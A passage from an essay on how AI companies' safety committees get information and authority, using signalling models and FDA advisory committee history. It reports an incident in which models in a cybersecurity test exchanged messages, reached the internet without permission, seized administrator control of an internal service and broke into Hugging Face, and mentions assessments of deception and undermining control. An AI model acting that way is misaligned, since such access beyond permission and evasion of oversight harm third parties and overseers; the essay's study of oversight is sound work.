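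Leaks are a more serious problem. "Safety adviser opposed launch" would make a damaging headline, and a chief executive who fears it may stop asking for written views or appoint people who are unlikely to object. The company can reduce the risk by limiting who receives the record and keeping technical details in a separate file. But keeping no record doesn't prevent leaks, because people can still describe a meeting to a reporter. Someone whose objection has reached the board may also feel less need to make it public.

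Recording everything could also push the real discussion out of the meeting. If members settle the question privately beforehand, even good minutes will miss how they reached the decision. Federal law discourages the whole FOMC from meeting privately in advance, but Greenspan could still visit governors individually. A company would find such conversations even harder to prevent. Collecting written views before the chair has had time to visit anyone would at least preserve what members initially thought.

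## What the committee is told, and by whom

Committee members who write down an honest view before a meeting still base it on papers that someone else prepared. OpenAI's staff write the capabilities and safeguards reports, and in 2024 OpenAI announced that its board committee "will be briefed by company leadership" on safety evaluations of major models. The board committee therefore learns about a launch from the executives whose decisions it has to check. The people who prepare the evidence know more than the people who vote on it, which economists call an information asymmetry. This can give the author of a report much of the committee's formal power.

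### Advice from someone who wants to launch

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows the facts but wants a slightly different outcome.

Suppose a model needs between zero and ten more weeks of safety work, with every length equally likely. Daniel, who runs the tests, knows how many weeks it needs. The committee doesn't know, but wants to allow exactly that many. Daniel would prefer one week less, perhaps because his bonus depends on the launch date.

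If the committee believed whatever number Daniel gave, he would subtract a week from his real estimate. If it expected this and added the week back, he would subtract two. No exact figure can be credible, because Daniel can always adjust for the committee's correction.

The committee can still learn something if Daniel is vague. He can credibly tell it only whether the work will be "short", meaning up to seven weeks, or "long", meaning seven to ten. The committee responds with the middle of that range, 3.5 weeks or 8.5. If the right answer is exactly seven, Daniel wants six, which is equally far from both responses, so he has nothing to gain by picking the wrong word.

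A model that needs one week of work and a model that needs six both get 3.5 weeks, so the second launches 2.5 weeks too early. If Daniel's bias were half a week, he could credibly use three categories instead of two. With a bias of 2.5 weeks or more, the committee would learn nothing from him.

On average, the committee misses the right delay by 1.45 weeks. It would miss by only about a week if it let Daniel decide. Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that handing a decision to a slightly biased expert can work better than asking for their advice. But Daniel would always launch too early, which should concern a safety committee more than launching too late.

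Crawford and Sobel assume that nobody can check what the adviser says. A capabilities report contains scores and transcripts that other people can check, so its author is more likely to leave out a bad result than to invent a good one. Two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, suggest that the committee should assume the worst about anything missing. If Daniel doesn't report the result of a hacking test, members should treat the test as failed. This works only if they know the test took place, so they need the list of planned tests before the results come in.

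### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over the decision (real authority). When a boss knows little about the options, a subordinate has real authority, because the boss will usually accept the subordinate's recommendation rather than risk choosing blindly.

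Suppose Daniel makes 100 recommendations, and the committee would reject 30 of them if it knew everything he knows. If members know enough to judge only one in five of those 30, they will reject six and approve the other 24. To an outsider, the committee would seem to reject some recommendations and have its rejections respected.

This description fits Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's board committee formally requested two delays and met no pushback. The testimony is equally consistent with a committee that understood every model and objected to only two, so the number of launches a committee stops is a poor measure of how much it controls.

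If members could judge three cases in five, they would reject 18 of the 30. Aghion and Tirole warn that closer checking can make subordinates put less effort into their proposals, because they expect to be overruled. Daniel might test less thoroughly if he thought the committee would redo his analysis. The model also implies that an overloaded boss gives up real authority, which is a good reason not to send every small chatbot update to the same five people who have to understand the dangerous models.

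### One advocate for each side

Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), explain why it may be better to have two biased investigators than one neutral one.

Suppose the company rewards Daniel when his report leads to a clear decision, and he finds strong evidence that the safeguards work. If he keeps looking and finds equally strong evidence that they fail, the committee will be as undecided as before and he will get no reward. He therefore has a reason to stop looking.

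The company could instead reward Daniel for building a good case for launching and his colleague Ruth for building a good case against it. Ruth would then have a reason to look for the evidence that Daniel would rather not find. The arrangement resembles a trial, with a lawyer for each side and a judge who decides.

Each advocate may also hide evidence that helps the other. This does limited harm if the other advocate can find the evidence independently, so Ruth needs the same access to the model as Daniel has. If she has only his report, she can point out its weak arguments but not the results it leaves out.

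### The models that skipped the line

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* described two occasions in the board's early years when someone bypassed it or, by one account, tried to.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said the model was not a huge risk but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under cross-examination, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

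In this case, people were using the model before the board had a chance to review it. The problem was not a biased report, and better rules for meetings can't fix it. A company can instead build its systems so that nobody, including a partner, can switch on a new model without a recorded approval.

The second dispute was about whether a model needed a review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go before the board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the head of the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's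 "were not the same thing". It cites *The New Yorker* as identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Accounts conflict on what happened next. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). But according to AI Directory's short summary of the testimony, Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway. If so, the review took place because one executive checked a claim with the person who had supposedly made it.

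Altman rejected the broader accusation of dishonesty when he testified on May 12. He denied creating a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and defended himself as an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Murati said her criticism was "completely management related". She gave specific testimony about the legal advice under oath, but it is one person's account of a private conversation, and she now runs a competing company.

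The old board of directors depended on its chief executive in the same way. Natasha McCauley, who voted to fire Altman in November 2023, testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept an executive skipping a review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts. The principle still seems right, because a committee that learns of skipped reviews only when something goes wrong will miss most of them.

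Anyone who claims that a model is exempt from review should have to send the committee a written explanation from the person who made that decision. Writing this would take a lawyer ten minutes, and Murati would not have had to compare two men's accounts.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The table shows the warnings inside OpenAI before and after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

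| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Models exchanged messages through a shared internal system and reached the internet without permission. | An internal team saw examples of both. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. | On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that models were exchanging messages. They advised that stopping the test "was not required". |
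| July 5 | A second alert led staff to discover that models had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. | Incident responders knew. The leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message exchange. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before. | Staff wanted to know, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. |
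| July 20 | Staff found evidence that OpenAI's own models were involved. | Responders told Hugging Face, and executives began to receive regular reports. |

Eight weeks passed between the first warning and the discovery. On-call staff knew about the message exchange in June, but the leaders above them still did not in early July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the models started breaking out again the next day.

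Warnings can get lost even if everybody is honest and, unlike Daniel, has no reason to mislead anyone. If a warning has to pass through three people and each passes it on 70% of the time, it reaches the top only 34% of the time.

The judgment on June 27 may also have seemed reasonable, because the test measured hacking ability and signs of hacking could easily look like the test working as planned. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the on-call staff had real authority over a decision that the company's leaders might have made differently. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is reviewing how it handles such incidents.

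A company can reduce its dependence on these judgments by listing events that staff must always report to the safety committee, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. Under that rule, the committee would have heard about the problem in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, but it would also have received some false alarms. The company could keep those manageable by asking for three-sentence reports instead of full ones, and by requiring someone outside the testing team to agree before a suspended test resumes.

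The public does not know whether anyone told the board's Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this and any action the committee took in response. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Outsiders may eventually learn more from the authorities. According to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), California's attorney general is investigating the incident, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

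### A part-time committee without visible staff

Even if someone had told the committee in May, it is unclear who would have followed up. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026. Most of the people it announced were hired to run its grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive of its own.

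OpenAI's restructuring terms require the company to give the nonprofit staff and resources at no cost. But OpenAI has not published the agreement for this support, so critics can't check how much the committee gets. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this is weak evidence about the committee's own support, but it suggests that he sees safety as mainly the company's job.

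The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't announced, such as outside lawyers or borrowed employees. Borrowed employees would reduce the workload, but they would still have a conflict of interest because they would be checking the work of colleagues they will later rejoin.

Paul Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who can question technical claims himself. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he is the second of the nonprofit's 11 directors who does not also sit on the company's board. But one part-time expert can't read everything, and the other members would depend on him much as they now depend on executives.

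Congress dealt with a similar problem in accounting after Enron collapsed. The directors on a board's audit committee are also part-time and review figures that executives prepare. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore made the audit committees of American listed companies responsible for hiring and overseeing the outside auditor. The committees can also hire their own advisers at the company's expense, and must have a procedure for employees to report accounting concerns confidentially. An AI company could give its safety committee the same powers without waiting for a law.

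### Giving the committee its own eyes

Two or three analysts who work only for the committee could read the full test results, question the testers and tell members where a summary is too generous. The committee should hire them and set their pay, and they should not be promised a later job in the product team. In the earlier example, if analysts enabled the committee to judge three in five cases instead of one in five, it would stop three times as many bad recommendations.

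Access to raw results is much less useful without such people. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks. Analysts could search them, sort them with other AI models, and read a random sample. Access also helps even when nobody uses it, because an author who knows the committee might open the original transcripts has less reason to describe them favorably.

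Assigning someone to argue the opposing case is easy, but it can become a formality. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) found that a group member who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who was only playing the role of an opponent. Ruth's role should therefore go to someone who already has doubts about the model, if there is such a person, and she should have weeks to test it. If the company appoints her 48 hours before the vote, she will have time to do little more than argue about Daniel's wording.

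Ruth's case is valuable even if she loses, because it gives the committee specific claims to check after the launch. But members may treat every dispute as evenly balanced because each side had a speaker. To prevent this, both advocates could state how likely they think a serious failure is. If Ruth argues as hard as she can against the launch and still puts the chance at one in 10,000, that is reassuring.

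### Employees who report problems

A direct line from an engineer to the committee would replace three steps with one. If the engineer uses it 70% of the time, warnings would reach the committee twice as often as they did through the three-person chain.

The reporting line also has to be fast. A report filed on May 26 could have met SB 53's three-month deadline for reaching directors and still arrived after the Hugging Face break-in. If a report concerns a model that is already running, the committee should receive it the day it is filed.

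Employees must also believe that reporting is safe. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves.

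Even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissal, other employees may have concluded that reporting a concern could get them fired. If fear halves the chance that an engineer reports a problem, the direct line loses its entire advantage over the old chain. A company could require the committee's agreement before dismissing anyone who has recently reported a safety concern. This would not protect people who leak secrets, but an executive would no longer decide alone whether someone had leaked them.

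### Assessors from outside

Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work inside the company in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own pilots in November. These arrangements could give a committee a second view, beyond that of its own staff and the company's testers, from people whose careers don't depend on the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. The company has given a team from METR what it calls employee-like access, and says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk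 to them as they would to colleagues, and likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although METR is there by invitation.

METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

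These terms got their first test in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

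That reason is plausible, because evidence about faster research is bound to include research secrets. But the public now has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Directors already have a duty to keep company secrets, though, so a board committee could read the unredacted version and question the people who wrote it.

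OpenAI has agreed to let at least one outside assessor report directly to its board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This direct contact may be the most useful part of the programme, because the committee otherwise relies on briefings from executives.

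The other terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only internally, and can read the models' written reasoning. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

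Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most to cause the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay in publication makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the committee should still hear about the flaw before it votes.

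In September, Altman had promised employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He thinks the pilots may well satisfy a separate commitment OpenAI made under a White House accord.

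Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was using that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

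If assessors found no sign of trouble because the company denied them access to the relevant evidence, the result is inconclusive, and the committee should treat it as if the test had not been run. The committee can ask executives to restore that access, and can refuse to count the assessment in the model's favour until they do.

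## When advisers vote and officials decide: the FDA's advisory committees

The FDA has regularly asked outside experts about new drugs since the 1960s, whereas AI companies have only just begun to let outsiders examine their models. FDA officials can ignore the experts' vote, much as OpenAI's chief executive can ignore the company's Safety Advisory Group.

### Who sits on a committee

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Regular members serve for up to four years. The two committees that review opioids each have 11 seats for regular members, including one for a consumer representative.

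The agency can also add temporary members for a single meeting. At 88 drug meetings from 2017 to 2021, the typical committee had 15 voting members, half of them temporary, as Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (2024).

Before each meeting, members list their investments, grants and consulting work on a form, along with the financial interests of their spouse and dependent children. FDA staff exclude anyone with a financial stake in the outcome unless the agency grants a waiver. It grants waivers when the stake is too small to matter or the committee needs that person's expertise, and must publish each one, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting.

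Exclusions and waivers are fairly rare. For 17 meetings of the opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations. Members had to sit out, or chose to, 15 times, and the agency granted one waiver. It went to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms, which was less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property. GAO criticised the FDA for keeping its method of judging financial conflicts private since 2019, when it withdrew its old guidance.

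It isn't clear how much conflicts of interest bias the votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. The paper reports stronger evidence that members' expertise affected their votes.

An AI company that copied the FDA's conflict-of-interest rule would have to exclude most of its staff from its safety committee, because AI companies usually pay employees partly in shares. It could still copy the FDA's practice of disclosure by telling the board how much of each committee member's wealth is in company stock.

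### From the briefing papers to the vote

Before the meeting, committee members read two sets of papers, one from the company and one from the FDA's own reviewers. The reviewers usually have the raw data from the company's trials and can rerun the analysis, so they may reach a different conclusion from the company's. At the meeting, which typically lasts a day, the company and the FDA's staff each present their case and answer questions. This is a little like the arrangement with Daniel and Ruth, although the FDA's reviewers don't have to argue against the drug.

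Members of the public can also speak. They gave 137 presentations at the 17 opioid committee meetings, and several speakers said the drug's maker had paid for their travel or lodging. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose such ties but doesn't require it. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 68% of patient groups receive industry money. If an AI company invites early users to describe a model to its safety committee, it should tell the committee who chose them.

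After discussing the evidence, members vote on questions that the agency wrote in advance, then explain their votes aloud. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 990 of these explanations from the cancer drug committee. Members described only 9% of their decisions as difficult. One said "It was 51-49 in my head", but a tally of yes and no votes would not show how close that decision was.

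The wording of the question affected how often members found the vote difficult. They found it difficult about 4% of the time when the FDA asked whether it should approve a drug, about 9% when it asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 19% when it asked whether it should withdraw an existing approval. One member thought the agency should approve a drug but hated having to answer whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

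Some questions let members ask for more evidence. In 2019, the cancer committee voted eight to five that the FDA should delay approving selinexor, a drug for a blood cancer, until the results of another trial were available. The FDA approved it without waiting. A vote to delay is still more useful to an official than a plain "no", because it identifies the evidence that could change the committee's mind. An AI company could offer its committee three choices: release the model now, release it if it passes a named test, or hold it back.

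### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, committee members generally voted aloud, one after another. In 1999, a committee considered Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question". Members now press electronic buttons at the same time and explain their votes only after voting has closed.

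The FDA made the change because it worried about herding, in which people follow earlier voters against their own judgment. Suppose each member reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time, and a drug is as likely to deserve approval as not. If the first two members vote yes, each vote multiplies the odds in the drug's favour by four, making them 16 to one. The third member reads the evidence as against approval, which divides the odds by four. They are still four to one in favour, so she votes yes. The fourth member has now heard three yes votes, but only the first two contain information about the drug. If he doesn't realise this, he will put the odds at 64 to one.

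Members may also agree because they have all seen the same evidence, so a unanimous vote doesn't prove herding. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change in procedure to separate these two explanations. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014, slightly more than half of them from after the change. The simultaneous votes helped them estimate how accurate and how cautious members were when nobody could follow anyone else. They then estimated how much the exact order of earlier votes had influenced members under the old procedure.

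About half of the members took earlier votes into account. About 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning the member would otherwise have voted the other way. That is roughly one vote per question on a committee of 13. Votes were unanimous 48% of the time under the old procedure and 29% under the new one. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular members (55% against 38%), which is unfortunate because the FDA invites temporary members for their special knowledge of the product.

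*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 drug and device meetings from 1999 to 2016, gives a different explanation for the fall in unanimous votes. Members who must vote without knowing how others will vote have more reason to question one another beforehand. After the change, committees discussed a wider range of topics, and members put more of their questions to one another and shared speaking time more equally. Once the researchers accounted for the wider discussion, the remaining effect of the voting method on unanimity was small enough to be due to chance.

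Drugs that committees recommended under the new procedure were also less likely to later need a prominent safety warning or leave the market. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because every committee switched at the same time and other things changed too. In 2007, for example, Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers, which may have affected who attended. Both explanations for the fall in unanimity could be partly right, and either would be a good reason for an AI company's committee to vote simultaneously.

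Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first in the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at split votes on an FDA panel for heart devices. Members whose seats had them speaking later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. This may be because early speakers persuade the others before anyone with a different view speaks. A company could draw the speaking order at random, with the chair still going last.

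### How often the FDA follows the vote

The results of two large studies seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it departs from their recommendations. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA went against the committee 22% of the time. It was stricter than the committee in three quarters of those cases. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA went against the vote 12% of the time, usually by being more lenient.

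The difference depends largely on how long the researchers waited before checking. The table gives Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs at two points in time. The second column leaves out eight votes because later votes on the same drugs replaced them.

| Committee's vote | FDA's action within a year | FDA's action by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
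| Against approval | Did not approve 58 of 66 (88%) | Did not approve 40 of 60 (67%) |

After a year, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that committees favoured, and had approved eight that they opposed. By late 2022, it had still not approved five of the favoured drugs, and had approved 20 of the opposed ones. The earlier study, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), shows a similar pattern. The FDA was stricter than the committee on 48 new products, but later approved 29 of them.

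An unfavourable vote therefore often delayed a drug without stopping it for good. Among drugs that won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies could use that time to collect more evidence, so a late approval may not mean the FDA ignored its advisers. But the agency rarely asked the advisers to look at the new evidence. Of the 66 drugs with an unfavourable vote, only six got a second vote, which was favourable each time. Of the other 60, 20 won approval without a second vote.

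Committees had less success when they wanted action on a drug that was already on sale. In the earlier study, the FDA departed from their advice after 13 of 27 meetings about safety measures such as new warnings. In 12 of those, the action it took within a year fell short of what the committee had recommended. Daval and colleagues, who covered different years and allowed more time, found that the FDA agreed with committees in 23 of 26 cases. The agency may simply have been slow to act, but an AI company should expect similar reluctance to restrict a model that customers already use.

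Even a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that advisers have much influence. If a committee and an agency each reached the right answer 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree 82% of the time even if officials never looked at the vote. Daval and colleagues also suggest that advisers may predict what the FDA was already going to do, or that the agency may organise a meeting to favour the answer it wants.

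### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two identical trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. A later analysis with more data suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% in one trial. The other trial still showed no benefit, but Biogen applied for approval.

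The committee met in November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing paper instead of separate ones, and it was favourable to the drug. An FDA statistician disagreed in a review that the agency included with the papers. The FDA asked the committee whether the successful trial could count as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given the other trial's results. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

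In June 2021, the FDA approved aducanumab on a different legal basis, called accelerated approval. This lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA relied on scans showing that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. At the November meeting, officials had told the committee that they weren't using amyloid in this way, so members never voted on whether removing it justified approval.

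Three members of the committee resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He also co-wrote Daval's study, so he isn't a neutral observer of how the FDA treats its advisers, though the study's figures come from public records.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and concluded in December 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". FDA staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and email exchanges with Biogen in one year and failed to document some of them properly. The agency considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review.

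The drug failed commercially. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

The FDA's reasoning about amyloid was plausible. Lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023 after a unanimous committee vote. But the agency could have asked its advisers to assess that reasoning in 2021, since the seven months between their vote on aducanumab and its approval left plenty of time for a second meeting.

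The FDA approved the drug despite the vote, though the vote probably made the drug harder to sell. Doctors and insurers could read in the transcript why ten experts had voted no. They could also see the weak trial results, so it is hard to say how much the vote itself affected sales.

### Fewer meetings, and panels that don't vote

The FDA now consults its committees much less often. It held 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Across all its products, it held 38 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings on drug applications in 2025, and the FDA went against the committee after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA had gone against its committees 16% of the time from 2020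 to 2024, but seven meetings are too few to establish a trend.

In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drugs, said of advisory committee meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed," according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. The agency had held none since July 2025. The next was due on April 30, 2026, to consider two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

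Meanwhile, the FDA had begun to hold "expert panels". *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) compares them with the older committees. The FDA doesn't screen panelists for conflicts of interest beforehand. They give short individual presentations, but don't debate the agency's questions or vote on them. Daval and Kesselheim argue that the panels may be unlawful, and that officials are using them to seek advice after making up their minds. The FDA's commissioner said his decision to remove prominent warnings from hormone therapy products for menopause was "based on" one such panel, although the panel had never made a joint recommendation.

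Formal committees can also lose their independence if officials control who joins them. Three FDA officials told Lawrence that the White House must now approve new members, a job that career staff used to handle. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides (small protein-like molecules), despite thin evidence that they work or are safe. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. This makes the vote harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose the members for their views.

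On September 30, the FDA (2026) called its committees a "cornerstone" of its work and began a nationwide search for new members. Another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner, took over around the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*), so the policy may change again.

### Advice that someone can ignore

Officials who dislike the committees complain that they are slow and expensive, and some committee members want reforms. But in one survey, 95% of current and former members wanted to keep voting on medical products, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. A vote gives outsiders a clear recommendation to compare with the FDA's decision. Without one, an official can pick a few favorable sentences from a long discussion and claim that the experts agreed.

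An AI company's advisory body usually meets in private, so an executive who ignores it may face no consequences. The company could change this by requiring the executive to write a page for the board and the advisers explaining which finding they reject and why. RAPS reports a similar proposal for the FDA from Daval and colleagues, who want the agency to address the merits of any advice it declines to follow.

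Even occasional overruling can substantially increase the share of unsafe models released. In the earlier example, a committee of five using majority rule would approve 16.3% of unsafe models and 83.7% of safe ones. Suppose an executive overrules one in eight of its recommendations against release, about the rate at which the FDA approved new drugs within a year of an unfavourable vote. If the executive chooses which ones to overrule for commercial reasons unrelated to safety, the company will release 26.8% of unsafe models and 85.7% of safe ones. The FDA has a better reason to overrule its advisers because its own reviewers have also studied the data, while an executive with no separate evidence would mostly add mistakes.

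If the executive wants to approve a model for a reason the advisers haven't considered, the case should go back to them first. For example, the advisers might oppose a launch because the model can find software flaws, and the executive might then decide that a new filter solves the problem. The advisers could test and discuss that claim in a day or two. If they have already rejected the filter as too weak, the executive can still overrule them but can't claim they overlooked the filter.

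The executive also shouldn't control when the body meets. The FDA can usually avoid an awkward vote by not calling a meeting. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, suggests that the agency avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals. OpenAI's rules are better on this point because the Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases whether a model needs a review.

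Advisers can also end up shielding decision-makers from criticism. Some FDA staff told Lawrence that the agency had held unnecessary meetings for political protection. A company could similarly announce that its safety group had "reviewed" a model without disclosing that most of the group wanted to hold it back. To prevent this, the company could agree that whenever it mentions the review publicly, it will also give the vote and say whether the executive followed it.

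The FDA's advisers can also resign in protest, as three did over aducanumab, and keep their jobs at universities and hospitals. An employee who resigns from an AI company gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. Including two or three outsiders in the advisory body would give it some members who can afford to leave.

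## Deadlines, rivals and the pressure to approve

Even an adviser who can afford to resign has to answer before the launch date. A deadline can change the adviser's answer even when the standard of evidence stays the same. Drug regulation has the longest record of this effect.

### Approving drugs just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and the agency aims to finish its reviews by a set date. It now allows about ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones.

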